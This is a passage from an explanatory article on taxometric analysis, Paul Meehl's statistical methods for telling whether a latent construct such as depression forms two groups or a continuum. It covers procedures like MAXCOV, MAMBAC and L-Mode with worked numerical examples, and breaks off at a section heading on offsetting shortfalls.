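# Taxometric analysis: deciding whether a latent construct is a category or a dimension

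## Differences of kind, differences of degree, and why correlations cannot tell them apart

Taxometric analysis is a family of statistical procedures for deciding whether people differ in kind or in degree on some trait or disorder, that is, whether they fall into two groups or lie along a continuum. Paul Meehl (1920–2003), an American clinical psychologist, began developing it in the 1960s. Psychologists have since used it mainly to study mental disorders and personality, but also infant attachment, vivid memories of public events and indigestion.

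Biological sex is a clear difference of kind. *Men and women are from Earth* (2013), a taxometric study of gender, treats it as one and reports that measures of physical strength and body build divide into two groups by sex. Height among adults of the same sex is a clear difference of degree, because no particular height separates tall people from short people. Depression is a disputed case. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, ask whether depressed and non-depressed people form two separate groups or whether everyone is on one spectrum. Clinicians assume both, since they diagnose depression as present or absent but also rate its severity on a scale that starts at zero. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, describe a similar ongoing debate over neurodevelopmental conditions such as autism.

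Clinicians infer depression from symptoms they can observe, such as poor sleep, low mood and lost appetite, which tend to occur together. Psychologists call depression a latent variable, meaning an unobserved attribute that supposedly explains why several measures go together. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this inference, from positive correlations to an underlying attribute, as the prevailing way of thinking in much of the study of individual differences. An indicator is an observed measure, such as a symptom score, that serves as evidence about the latent variable.

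A latent variable is taxonic if two latent groups underlie the scores, and dimensional if people vary by degree along one or more continua. The taxon is the conjectured group, and the complement is everyone outside it. Ruscio's *Taxometrics* (2015) describes the convention that the taxon is the higher-scoring group. The taxon's base rate is its share of the sample, so 50 psychopaths among 500 prisoners would be a base rate of .10. Indicator validity is the difference between the average scores of the taxon and the complement, divided by the standard deviation (SD) within the groups, a measure known as Cohen's d. If the taxon averages 25 on a scale and the complement 15, with an SD of 5 within each group, the validity is 2.

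Some classes exist simply by definition, such as the class of people over six feet tall. Meehl (1965), in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, wanted "taxon" to mean something stronger, so that whether a taxon exists would be an empirical question. The members of a taxon share something, in the simplest case a germ or a gene, that makes their signs cluster, though they may still differ a good deal from one another. The form of the scores does not show whether a construct is a category or a dimension, because a questionnaire produces graded scores even when there are two underlying groups, and a yes-or-no checklist sorts people into two groups even when the underlying trait is continuous.

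### What depends on the answer

Whether a disorder is a category or a dimension determines what a diagnostic cut-off score means. If there are two groups, some cut-off separates them with the fewest errors, and researchers can look for it and get it wrong. If there is only a continuum, the cut-off is a convention and has to be justified by something outside the diagnosis, such as evidence about who benefits from treatment. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* makes this point about teenagers with little guilt or empathy. Ruscio remarks that a court or clinic can still sort people into psychopaths and non-psychopaths, whatever the latent structure of psychopathy.

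Latent structure also affects test construction. A test that sorts people into two groups needs items that work well near the boundary, whereas a test that places people on a continuum needs items spread over its whole length. In research, a mismatch between the measure and the latent structure reduces statistical power. If a trait is normally distributed, splitting people at the median lowers a correlation of .50 with some outcome to .40, because everyone in the same half is now treated as identical. The opposite mistake is to treat small score differences between members of the same group as meaningful.

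Whether a disorder is a category or a dimension matters most for explaining its causes, but this is also where the inference is loosest. According to Ruscio and Wang, a dimensional disorder may result from several causes that simply add up, such as genetic predisposition and environmental stress. A categorical disorder requires a cause that is either present or absent, such as a traumatic event, or causes that accumulate, interact or push a person over a threshold. A taxonic result therefore counts against an account in which many small influences only add up smoothly, but it does not by itself point to a single gene or event.

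Meehl (1995), in *Bootstraps taxometrics*, insisted that the choice between categories and dimensions is "not a matter of convention or preference". Researchers should use data to decide, but the most obvious checks are poor at telling the two apart.

### Two groups behind a single hump

Plotting the scores and looking for two humps, which is how most people would begin, can miss two real groups. The combined heights of men and women are an example, although statistics textbooks have long used them to illustrate a two-humped distribution. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) checked this against a US national survey, in which men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with SDs of 2.92 and 2.75. An equal mixture of two normal curves with those values has one hump.

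The reason is the shape of the normal curve, which is domed within one SD of its mean and bowl-shaped further out. Suppose two groups have equal sizes and equal SDs. If their means are less than 2 SD apart, both curves are domed at the midpoint between the means, and their sum peaks there. If the means are more than 2 SD apart, both curves are bowl-shaped at the midpoint, and the sum dips there. At exactly 2 SD, the sum still has one hump, with a flat top. Schilling and colleagues trace this result to a 1904 paper by Helguerro. The means usually have to be further apart when the groups differ in size. With equal SDs and a 30:70 split, they must be about 2.7 SD apart before a second hump appears.

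Few psychological indicators separate any two groups that widely, so a single hump is no evidence against a taxon. Two humps are weak evidence for one. A well-known photograph of Penn State students lined up by height shows two humps, although the men's and women's averages differed by 5.6 inches and normal curves would have needed a difference of about 6.05. Students' tendency to round their heights up to popular figures such as six feet may partly explain such pictures. Chance can also produce two humps. A 1914 photograph of 175 male students at a Connecticut college, all measured in their stocking feet, shows two humps as well.

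### The same correlations from groups and from a continuum

A researcher with several indicators can examine their correlations instead of the histogram. Suppose half of a sample belongs to a taxon and half to its complement. The taxon averages +1 on every indicator and the complement averages −1, with an SD of 1 in each group. The indicators are independent within each group, so a taxon member's score on one does not help predict that person's score on another.

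Each indicator then has a variance of 2. One unit comes from the spread inside the groups, and the other from the distance of the two group means from the overall mean of 0. The indicators also correlate in the sample as a whole, even though they do not inside the groups, because a person with a high score on one is probably in the taxon and so probably has a high score on the next. Meehl worked out how much covariance this mixing produces:

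cov(x, y) = P × Q × (difference between the group means on x) × (difference between the group means on y)

Here P is the base rate and Q is 1 − P. In the example, the covariance is .5 × .5 × 2 × 2 = 1. Dividing this by the variance of 2 gives a correlation of .50 between every pair of indicators.

Now take a sample with no groups in it. Each person has a position F on a single continuum, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each indicator equals F plus its own normally distributed error, which also has a variance of 1, so the variance of each indicator is again 1 + 1 = 2. Any two indicators share only F, so their covariance is the variance of F, which is 1, and their correlation is again .50.

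The two covariance matrices are identical, however many indicators there are. Ordinary factor analysis, the standard technique for reducing many correlated measures to a few underlying dimensions, takes the covariance matrix as its input, so it will extract the same single factor from both samples, with a loading of .71 for each indicator. A researcher who reads that factor as proof of a continuum will be wrong about one of the samples.

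The two samples do differ in some ways. A single indicator in the two-group sample has its groups 2 SD apart, so its histogram has one hump, but with a flatter top than a normal curve of the same variance (a height of 0.24 at the center, against 0.28). Someone who knew that scores within each group were normal could use this to detect the groups, but Ruscio notes that even scales designed to produce normal scores often produce skewed ones. Adding indicators together helps more, since the total of three puts the groups about 3.5 SD apart, enough for two clear humps. But this example is idealized. With three independent indicators of validity 1.25, the total separates the groups by only 2.2 SD, too little for a second hump if one group makes up 30% of the sample, and any correlation left within the groups reduces the separation further. The samples also differ in how the covariance between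 two indicators changes from low to high scorers on a third, and Meehl based his best-known procedure on this difference.

Cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups by the similarity of their scores, makes the opposite error and can find groups where none exist. Suppose a researcher measures three indicators in the sample without groups and asks a common clustering program for two clusters. The best solution splits the sample at the middle of the total scores. The upper half then averages 0.92 on each indicator and the lower half −0.92, with an SD of 1.07 within each half. This gives an apparent indicator validity of 1.7, which is quite respectable, even though the program created the boundary itself.

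*Probing the overarching continuum theory* shows this problem in real data. It clustered children with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but the clusters differed in severity and the plot looked more like a continuum than like separate groups, so the study added an unplanned taxometric analysis. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* makes the general criticism that ordinary measurement models assume the nature of the variable from the start: factor models assume continua, and latent class analysis assumes groups. A good fit shows that the assumption is compatible with the data, and in the matched example the correlations are compatible with both assumptions.

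### Meehl's schizotypes and the first trials

Meehl came to the problem through schizophrenia. He held that roughly 10% of people carry a discrete inherited liability to it, which he called schizotypy, and that most of them never develop the illness. If he was right, the population contains a taxon whose members mostly look well and whom no available test can identify with certainty. By Meehl's account, experienced clinicians' estimates of the share of schizotypes among psychiatric outpatients ranged from 10% to 90%. Given that disagreement, he thought even an imprecise method was worth trying if it narrowed the range.

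Researchers usually validate a sign by comparing it with a criterion, a trusted independent record of who has the condition, but schizotypy had no criterion. Meehl took encouragement from the history of medicine, where doctors had often revised their opinion of a symptom before anyone knew the cause of the disease. In Meehl's invented example, a physician who had seen enough cases of "Fisbee's syndrome" might conclude that Fisbee had trusted "Fisbee's sign" too much. The physician could base this conclusion only on how the sign occurred together with the other signs. Meehl wanted to make this kind of reasoning mathematical, using relations among fallible indicators to test whether a taxon existed, estimate its base rate, and find out how good each indicator was.

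Meehl set out the first version in a technical report of May 1965. The University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014) lists eight more reports in the series by 1974, several of them written with Robert Golden. The reports had yellow covers, and readers called them the "yellow monsters", according to Ruscio and Wang. They circulated informally and contain mistakes. For example, Golden, Meehl and a colleague conceded in 1974 that attempted proofs for one procedure had not worked. The university advises trusting the later publications where they disagree with the reports.

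To test the methods, Meehl needed a taxon whose members he could identify for certain. Biological sex was a good choice because it was already recorded, and men and women answer some personality questions quite differently. In *Identifying Latent Clinical Taxa, III*, Meehl, Lykken and colleagues (1969) analyzed the records of 410 men and 665 women from a hospital's psychiatric population as if their sex were unknown. They used one indicator, the masculinity–femininity scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. They assumed that scores were roughly normal within each sex, tried 120 combinations of a number of men, a mean and a standard deviation, and compared the distribution each implied with the real one.

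The best-fitting combination had 400 men with a mean of 25, close to the true mean of 24.73. Its SD of 7 was further from the true value of 5.75. The men's and women's averages were about 2 SD apart, so normal curves in those proportions would have combined into a single hump, but the method still recovered the groups' sizes and means. However, a combination with only 200 men fitted almost as well, and the authors admitted that this might have made an investigator who didn't know the true values nervous.

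Golden and Meehl (1973), in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa, IV*, tested the three-indicator method on 430 male and 675 female patients. They first built their indicators with factor analysis. The resulting scales were internally consistent but nearly useless, with men and women only about 1 SD apart, because factor analysis favors items that correlate within each sex over items that separate the sexes. They then chose the 60 MMPI items that best distinguished men from women and divided them into three scales of 20. With these scales, the method estimated the proportion of men at .405 to .430, depending on the scale, compared with a true proportion of .389, and classified 86% of the patients correctly.

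The result was better than expected given how far the data departed from the idealized model. Within each sex, the three scales correlated with one another at .27 to .53, whereas the model assumes zero. Correlation that remains within the taxon or the complement is called nuisance covariance. The main method still worked because it requires two indicators to be uncorrelated only among people with nearly the same score on a third. However, a cross-check that applied Meehl's covariance formula to the whole sample failed. It implied that P × Q was .535, which is impossible because the product of a proportion and its remainder cannot exceed .25.

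Both trials used samples already known to contain two groups. They tested whether the methods could recover the groups' sizes and averages, but not what the methods would return for a continuum. Golden and Meehl also used the record of each patient's sex to choose their items, and researchers looking for schizotypes have no comparable record of who is one.

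## How the taxometric procedures tell groups from a continuum

Each standard taxometric procedure produces a graph whose expected shape depends on whether the latent variable is taxonic (two groups) or dimensional (a continuum).

In most of the procedures, the researcher orders people from low to high on one indicator, called the input indicator. The researcher then calculates a statistic, such as a mean or a covariance, on one or more output indicators at successive points along that order. Any indicator can serve as input or output, so researchers usually run a procedure several times with the roles exchanged.

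The two matched samples illustrate each procedure. In both, every pair of indicators correlates at .50. One sample has two equal-sized groups that average +1 and −1 on every indicator, and the other has a single continuum, F, with error added to each indicator. Below, x is the input indicator, and y and z are output indicators.

### MAXCOV: covariance in successive slices

MAXCOV ("maximum covariance") is the oldest of the procedures and needs three indicators, x, y and z. The researcher sorts people by x, divides them into slices called windows, and calculates the covariance of y and z within each window. Meehl and Yonce (1996) devoted a monograph to the procedure, *Taxometric Analysis: II*, but the reasoning goes back to Meehl's first report.

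Ruscio illustrates the procedure with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. The shortest tenth of the sample is mostly women, among whom voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity are unrelated, so the covariance between them is near zero. The tallest tenth is mostly men, and the covariance is again near zero. People of medium height include both sexes. Since women tend to score higher on both measures, a high score on one goes with a high score on the other in this group, and the covariance is positive. A plot of the covariance against height therefore rises to a peak and then falls.

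The formula for this extends the one that Meehl used for a whole sample. Let p be the taxon's share of the people in one window, in lower case to distinguish it from P, the base rate in the whole sample. The covariance of y and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Among the taxon members in the window, the average product equals their own covariance plus the product of their two means, and the same is true of the complement. Weighting the two groups by p and 1 − p, and then subtracting the product of the window's overall means, leaves three terms:

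cov(y, z) = p × (covariance in the taxon) + (1 − p) × (covariance in the complement) + p(1 − p) × (difference between the group means on y) × (difference between the group means on z)

Hidegkuti and De Boeck call this result the General Covariance Mixture Theorem in *A comparison of two approaches to investigate the categorical vs. dimensional nature*. If the indicators are independent within each group, the first two terms are zero. The mean differences are then the same in every window, so the covariance varies only with p(1 − p). That product is zero in a window with members of only one group and is largest, at .25, in a window with equal numbers of both.

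In the two-group sample, both mean differences are 2, so the covariance is 4p(1 − p). People with an input score of 0 are equally likely to come from either group, so the covariance there is 1.00. At an input score of +1, 88% of people belong to the taxon and the covariance is 0.42. At +2, 98% belong to it and the covariance is 0.07. The covariance falls in the same way at negative scores.

The continuum gives a flat line. A person's score on x is partly error, so it gives only an imprecise estimate of the person's position, F. Among people with the same x score, F still has a variance of 0.50, compared with 1 in the whole sample, and this variance is the same at every value of x. Since y and z share only F, their covariance is also 0.50 at every value of x. Factor analysis could not tell the two samples apart, but plotting this covariance against x gives a peak for the groups and a flat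 line for the continuum.

Real curves are much rougher than this. Suppose a researcher divides 600 people from the continuum into ten windows of 60. Each window's covariance then has a standard error of about 0.20, so a line that should be flat at 0.50 will typically range between 0.2 and 0.8. Some of these curves will appear to have a peak. Meehl and Yonce's monographs printed curves for artificial data of both kinds, 700 data sets by Ruscio and Wang's count, so that researchers could see how much irregularity to expect at different sample sizes. Skewed scores can also tilt the line, so expecting it to be flat assumes that scores are roughly normal.

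### When the indicators correlate inside the groups

The first two terms of the formula matter when there is nuisance covariance. In the simplest case, y and z correlate at .30 inside each group but neither correlates with x. The whole curve then rises by 0.30, to 1.30 at the center and 0.37 at ±2, so the peak stays the same height above the ends. If the correlation exists only in the taxon, the right side of the curve rises and the left side barely moves, because taxon members are concentrated on the right. A researcher could misread the resulting slope.

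This helps explain why Meehl, as Hidegkuti and De Boeck report, thought that correlations of up to .30 within the groups were acceptable, and that higher ones might be too if they were similar in both groups.

Nuisance covariance that involves the input indicator is a bigger problem. If all three indicators correlate at .30 inside each group, and scores within groups are normal, the covariance in the example is 0.70 at the center, 0.42 at ±1 and 0.24 at ±2. The peak rises less than half as far above the ends as it did before. A taxon member with the same x score as a complement member is a low scorer for the taxon, and so tends to score low for the taxon on y and z too. This brings the two groups' means on y and z closer together within each window. With ordinary sampling error added, a real taxon can therefore produce a curve that is hard to distinguish from a flat one.

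### From the peak to the base rate

The MAXCOV peak locates the best cut on x for classifying people, where everyone above the cut is assigned to the taxon and everyone below it to the complement. Moving the cut up corrects more errors than it creates only while the people just above it are mostly from the complement, so the best cut is where the two groups are equally frequent. Meehl called this the hitmax cut because it maximizes correct classifications, or "hits". The peak falls there because p(1 − p) is largest where the groups are equally frequent. In the two-group example, the hitmax cut is at 0 and misclassifies 16% of people.

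A smaller taxon moves the cut, and the peak with it, to the right. If the taxon makes up 25% of the sample and everything else in the example stays the same, the groups are equally frequent at an input score of 0.55, and about 79% of the sample scores below that point. The curve is lopsided, with a covariance of 0.17 at −1 and 0.82 at +1. Ruscio notes that with 10% men and 90% women, the peak may not appear until the ninth or tenth decile of height. The curve would then climb all the way to the right-hand edge of the graph.

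To estimate the base rate, a researcher treats the peak covariance as that of an even mixture, where p, the taxon's share of the window, is .5 and p(1 − p) is .25. The product of the two mean differences is then four times the peak covariance, which in the example is 4 × 1.00 = 4. Dividing the covariance in any other window by this product gives p(1 − p) for that window, which can be solved for p. At an input score of +1, p(1 − p) is 0.42 ÷ 4 = .105, so p is either .12 or .88. The window is above the hitmax cut, so p is .88. To get the base rate, the researcher multiplies each window's p by the number of people in it, adds up the results and divides by the sample size.

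The weak point of this calculation is that it relies on one window. The highest covariance in a noisy curve is probably somewhat too high, because chance helped make it the highest. An inflated peak lowers the estimate of p(1 − p) in every other window, making those windows look purer than they are.

Meehl's original method took more steps. On each of two indicators, he located the cut that classifies the same proportion of the taxon and the complement correctly. He then found the proportions of people who fell above both cuts, below both, or above one and below the other. These proportions gave him three independent equations with three unknowns: the base rate and the accuracy of each cut. Once he had solved for the base rate, he could work out the two groups' means on any indicator. In the hitmax window of another indicator, the average score is midway between the group means, while in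 the whole sample it is the average of those means weighted by the base rate. He could therefore solve for the group means from these two observed averages.

With these estimates, researchers can classify individuals by using Bayes' rule to combine the base rate with the accuracy of each cut. In the two-group example, someone above the hitmax cut on all three indicators has a 99% chance of being in the taxon, and someone above it on only two has an 84% chance. Meehl suggested that theoretical research, such as tests of a genetic model, could concentrate on people whose probabilities are close to zero or one.

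He also noticed that the two outputs can be yes-or-no signs, such as whether a patient has ever married, instead of graded scores, as long as the input indicator is quantitative. The researcher then plots the proportion of people in the window who have both signs, minus the product of the proportions who have each sign. The same formula applies, except that it uses differences in how often the two groups show each sign instead of differences between their means.

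Meehl used the term "bootstraps effect" for cases in which a measure turns out to be more accurate than the cruder criteria researchers first used to validate it. In his most surprising case, researchers can show that a sign never errs. Suppose they know the base rates in two populations from other evidence, and the sign's frequency differs between the populations by exactly as much as the base rates do. If the sign works equally well in both populations, it must be perfect, because any errors would make the difference smaller. Meehl gave the example of Huntington's disease, which a child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. To qualify as perfect, a sign already known to have some validity for the gene would have to appear in half of these children and in no children of unaffected parents.

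### MAXEIG and MAXSLOPE: the same idea with more indicators or fewer

MAXCOV uses only two output indicators at a time, so a researcher with more than three indicators has to run it on many triplets. Four indicators give 12 possible curves, and five give 30. MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") can include all the remaining indicators in one calculation. For each window, the researcher takes the covariance matrix of the output indicators, replaces the variances on the diagonal with zeros, and finds the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue summarizes how strongly the output indicators vary together in the weighted combination where they do so most.

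The zeros remove each indicator's variance, which includes its own random error, so that the matrix reflects only what the indicators share. With two outputs, the matrix contains only their covariance, and the largest eigenvalue is the absolute value of that covariance. With three outputs that all covary equally, the eigenvalue is twice the covariance. Adding a fourth indicator to the matched samples would therefore give a MAXEIG curve of 2.00 at the center, 0.84 at ±1 and 0.14 at ±2 for the two groups, and a flat line at 1.00 for the continuum. Unlike a MAXCOV value, the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix can never be negative. Where the true covariances are zero, random error therefore scatters MAXCOV values on both sides of zero but pushes MAXEIG values up.

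Researchers usually run MAXEIG with overlapping windows, each sharing 90% of its members with the next. In a sample of 600, fifty non-overlapping windows would hold 12 people each, far too few to estimate a stable covariance. With 90% overlap, each of the fifty holds about 100 people, and each step along the curve replaces about ten of them. The overlap smooths the curve but adds no information, and a run of neighboring high points may come from the same few people.

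MAXSLOPE is a seldom-used substitute when a sample has only two indicators, so there is no second output indicator to covary with the first. The researcher plots y against x, draws a smooth curve through the average of y at each value of x, and measures its slope. In the two-group sample, the average of y is close to −1 among low scorers on x and close to +1 among high scorers. It changes fastest in between, where the mixture shifts from mostly complement to mostly taxon. The slope is 1.00 at the center, 0.42 at x = ±1 and 0.07 at x = ±2. In the continuum, the average of y follows a straight line with a slope of 0.50.

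These are exactly the MAXCOV values, but the match depends on the example's groups being normal with equal SDs. If one group is more spread out, the mixture may change fastest at a point where the groups are not equally frequent. *The MAXSLOPE taxometric procedure* identifies a condition under which the steepest point coincides with the hitmax cut, but concludes that the two points differ in most distributions. The steepest point is therefore a less reliable guide than the MAXCOV peak for placing a diagnostic cut-off.

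### MAMBAC: means on either side of a moving cut

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut" and also requires only two indicators. The researcher sorts people by x, makes a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the mean of y below the cut from the mean of y above it. Repeating the subtraction as the cut moves upward in steps produces the curve. Meehl and Yonce (1994) presented the procedure in *Taxometric Analysis: I*, a monograph published two years before the one on MAXCOV.

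With the cut at 0 in the two-group sample, 84% of the people above it are taxon members. The mean of y is 0.683 above the cut and −0.683 below it, a difference of 1.37. With the cut at +2, nearly everyone above it belongs to the taxon, but their mean on y is only 0.98. Inside the taxon, x and y are unrelated, so choosing people with extreme x scores cannot raise the mean of y above the taxon's own mean of 1. Most of the taxon is now below the cut, which raises the mean there to −0.09, so the difference falls to 1.07.

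The continuum has no such ceiling. People with extreme scores on x tend to have extreme positions on F, and therefore extreme scores on y. At a cut of 0, the difference is 1.13. At +2, the few people above the cut average 1.32 on y and everyone else averages −0.11, a difference of 1.43. The curve is lowest in the middle and rises toward both ends, so Hidegkuti and De Boeck call it a dish and *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* calls it bowl-shaped.

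| Score on the input indicator | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCOV, two groups | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| MAXCOV, continuum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MAMBAC, two groups | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| MAMBAC, continuum | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.43 |

The MAMBAC values are closer together than the MAXCOV values, but they are steadier because every calculation uses the whole sample. They are less steady at the ends of the curve, where one of the two means comes from few people. In a sample of 600, only about 48 people score above +2 in either version of the example, and the contrast between 1.07 and 1.43 depends on them. By default, Ruscio and Wang's software makes its first and last cuts 25 people from each end, so that every mean is based on at least 25 people.

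The two ends of a taxonic curve also give an estimate of the base rate, P. When the cut is very high, the people above it are all taxon members and the people below it are practically the whole sample. The difference between their means is then the taxon's mean minus the sample mean, which equals 1 − P times the distance between the two groups' means. By the same argument, the difference at a very low cut is P times the distance between the groups' means. Dividing the left end by the sum of the two ends therefore gives P. In the example, both ends approach 1, so the estimate is .5.

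The hump is much less clear when the taxon is small. With a base rate of 25% and the other values unchanged, the curve starts near 0.5 on the left, climbs to 1.51 at a cut of about +1.8, and then declines only to 1.50. That decline is too small to see in real data, so the curve would appear to rise to the right and level off instead of forming the textbook hump.

This calculation also conflicts with a common description of MAMBAC. Ruscio and Wang place the peak near the hitmax cut, the one that best separates the two groups, which is true when the groups are equal in size. With the 25% taxon, the hitmax cut is at 0.55, and the curve is still rising there. Meehl described the forerunner of MAMBAC in 1968 as another way of finding the hitmax cut, and he and Golden used it in 1973 as a consistency test. According to the University of Minnesota's notes, his attempts in those two reports to prove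 that the peak falls at the hitmax cut failed.

Meehl's 1965 report already contained a version with a sound proof. He multiplied the difference between the two means by the number of people above the cut and the number below it. The product is largest at the score where the two groups' distributions would cross if the groups were equal in size. In the example, that score is 0 whatever the base rate. The plain MAMBAC difference omits this weighting, so small groups at the extremes have more influence on the curve's shape. A peak is still evidence for a taxon, but its position is a poor basis for choosing a cut-off score.

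### L-Mode: one hump or two on the first factor

In L-Mode, short for "latent mode", the researcher enters all the indicators (at least three) into a factor analysis, without making cuts or choosing an input indicator. Each person receives an estimated score on the first factor, and a graph shows how those scores are distributed. The graph should have two humps if there is a taxon and one if the construct is a continuum.

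Factor analysis extracts the same factor, with the same loadings, from both matched samples, but L-Mode uses the distribution of people's scores on that factor, which differs between the samples. When the indicators are equally good, the factor score amounts to a rescaled total of them. Three indicators are enough for the two groups' scores to form clear humps, here at −1 and +1, while the continuum's scores form a single normal curve.

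The position of each hump gives an estimate of the taxon's base rate, P. Factor scores are scaled so that the factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the whole sample. If the factor only separates two groups, this scaling puts the taxon at √((1 − P)/P) and the complement at −√(P/(1 − P)). For example, a 25% taxon would be at 1.73 and its complement at −0.58. A researcher can solve for P from either hump's position, and the two estimates should agree.

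When the construct is a continuum, the base rates estimated from the two modes disagree badly. Ruscio and Wang's software searches for one mode to the left of zero and another to the right, and it reports both even when the distribution has only one hump. If that hump is centered on zero, the two "modes" are just on either side of it. The left one gives a base rate estimate near 0, and the right one gives an estimate near 1.

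L-Mode still relies on finding two humps, and a combination of weak indicators may not separate the groups enough to show them, even where MAXCOV's formula would still predict a peak. More indicators help. In simulations with eleven rating-scale items, Hidegkuti and De Boeck found that L-Mode distinguished categorical from dimensional data very well, whereas MAXCOV and MAMBAC did rather poorly. L-Mode had the advantage of combining all eleven items into a single score. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, a methods paper for research on children's mental models, applies L-Mode, MAMBAC and MAXEIG to artificial data of each kind and shows the three sets of curves together.

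### Why the procedures have to agree

Each of these graphs can mislead on its own because of sampling error, nuisance covariance or an unfavorable base rate. Meehl therefore required agreement among several procedures that use the data in different ways. In 1995, he described MAMBAC and MAXCOV as independent tests of the conjecture that a taxon exists. Ruscio and Wang compare this requirement to replication and would ideally extend it to samples from different populations and different measures of the same construct. In their view, neither a single result nor a set of conflicting results is a good basis for a conclusion.

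The rule is useful only to the extent that the procedures differ. MAXCOV and MAXEIG are not independent tests, because both track how the covariance among output indicators changes with the mixture of groups. With three indicators and positive covariances, they plot the same values, so a sampling accident that creates a false peak in one will create it in the other. Ruscio and Wang report that the two procedures gave remarkably similar results in simulations, and their software offers only MAXEIG. Ruscio adds MAXSLOPE to the same family. He treats MAMBAC and L-Mode as more distinct, since MAMBAC compares means and L-Mode examines the distribution of a combined score.

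That makes a sample with only two indicators a doubtful case. The software then runs MAMBAC and MAXSLOPE, which both depend on how the average of y changes with x. MAXSLOPE measures the steepness of that curve, and MAMBAC averages the curve above and below each cut. If the curve bends for a reason unrelated to groups, such as a questionnaire that fails to distinguish among high scorers, both graphs may change. The same caution applies to the curves from a single procedure. Four indicators give 12 MAMBAC curves, but all 12 come from the same people and the same four measures.

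Meehl also proposed consistency tests that compare numbers instead of shapes. One of them uses the estimated base rate and group means to predict the covariance of y and z in the whole sample. In the two-group example, the prediction is .5 × .5 × 4 = 1, which is correct. If a researcher mistakenly applied MAXCOV's formulas to the continuum, they would take the flat line's height of 0.50 as the peak and estimate a base rate of .5 and a product of mean differences of 2. The predicted covariance would then be .5 × .5 × 2 = 0.50, half the true value of 1, which would reveal the mistake.

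In real data, nuisance covariance can make the same test reject a genuine taxon, as it did with Golden and Meehl's male and female patients. A later index with a similar aim measures how well the taxometric estimates reproduce the entire covariance matrix. According to Hidegkuti and De Boeck, Waller and Meehl proposed a threshold of .90 for this index based on a small simulation, but later simulations suggested that the index was a rather poor guide to latent structure.

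Another popular test is whether every curve gives the same base rate. Ruscio explains that the formulas produce an estimate even for a continuum, but the estimates should not agree on one value unless a real taxon has that size. The matched continuum is a counterexample. Its MAMBAC curves are all the same symmetrical bowl, with ends of equal height, so each gives a base rate of .5. Without sampling error, MAXCOV's flat line also gives .5. Sampling error would scatter the estimates, especially MAXCOV's, but close agreement around .5 is still weak evidence for a taxon.

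In 2010, Ruscio and his colleagues set three criteria for any consistency test. A test should be shown to distinguish taxonic from dimensional data, add something to the tests already in use, and come with an objective rule for interpreting the result. According to Ruscio, researchers have rigorously examined relatively few of the many proposed tests against any of these criteria.

Meehl admitted in 1965 that he had no such rule. He did not want to use significance tests, because real data were almost certain to depart from his idealized model to some degree, and a large enough sample would always reveal it. He cared more about how far the data could depart from the model before the estimates stopped being useful, and he hoped that simulations would eventually show this. Until then, he inspected the numbers for rough agreement. With several procedures, many possible pairings of indicators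 and no fixed standard of agreement, researchers had considerable freedom in what to run and report. Ruscio and Wang consider this a substantial risk, since someone who expected a taxon could favor the tests that seemed to show one.

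## Choosing the people and the measures

A researcher has to decide whom to study and what to measure before drawing any curve. Poor decisions can hide a real taxon or create a pseudotaxon, an apparent taxon that comes from the sampling or the measurement. Ruscio and Wang list the usual requirements, which come from Meehl's work and later simulations.

| Feature of the data | Usual requirement | Problem if a study falls short |
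|---|---|---|
| Sample size | At least 300 people | Each point on a curve is based on too few people |
| Taxon size | At least 50 members | Too few members to form a visible peak |
| Base rate | At least .10 | The peak is at the far edge of the graph |
| Number of indicators | At least 2, or 3 for MAXEIG and L-Mode | The procedure cannot run |
| Ordered values per indicator | At least 4 | Too many people have tied scores |
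| Indicator validity | At least 1.25 SD | The peak is too low to stand out from sampling error |
| Correlations within groups | At most .30 | Nuisance covariance hides or distorts the peak |

### The reasons for the minimums

The sample has to be large because most procedures divide it up. Halving a sample from 600 to 300 cuts each of fifty overlapping windows from about 100 people to 51. In the matched continuum, this raises the standard error of each point from 0.16 to 0.22.

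The taxon needs enough members because the MAXCOV peak appears at the hitmax cut, the score where taxon and complement members are equally frequent, and few people score above that cut when the taxon is a small share of the sample. If the groups are 2 SD apart on the input indicator, as in the two-group example, and the taxon makes up 10% of the sample, about 6% of people score above the cut, or 19 people in a sample of 300. At a base rate of 2%, only 0.5% do, or 25 people in a sample of 5,000, even though that sample contains 100 taxon members. A study therefore has to meet the requirements for taxon size and base rate separately. A sample of 300 with a base rate of .10 also falls short because it has only 30 taxon members.

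Validity has a large effect because the height of the peak depends on the square of the validity. If the two groups are equal in size and the indicators are independent within them, the covariance at the peak is a quarter of that square, which is 1.00 for a validity of 2, 0.39 for 1.25 and 0.16 for 0.8. A weak input indicator also sorts people less cleanly, so the curve falls less toward its ends. Two SDs from the center, it has fallen by 0.28 if the validity is 1.25, but by only 0.07 if the validity is 0.8, which is usually less than the sampling error in a single window.

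The minimum number of indicators depends on how each procedure works. L-Mode, for example, needs at least three because a factor analysis of two indicators has only one correlation to estimate two loadings from.

The .30 limit on within-group correlations is meant to keep nuisance covariance small compared with the covariance that the groups produce. But at the minimum validity of 1.25, two equal-sized groups produce a peak covariance of only 0.39, and a within-group correlation of .30 adds 0.30 to it. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* uses a relative standard: indicators should correlate much less within the groups than in the full sample. This standard is hard to meet when the taxon is small. Indicators with a validity of 1.25 and within-group correlations of .30 correlate at .50 in the full sample if the groups are equal in size, but at only .39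 if the taxon makes up 10% of the sample.

### What can offset a shortfall

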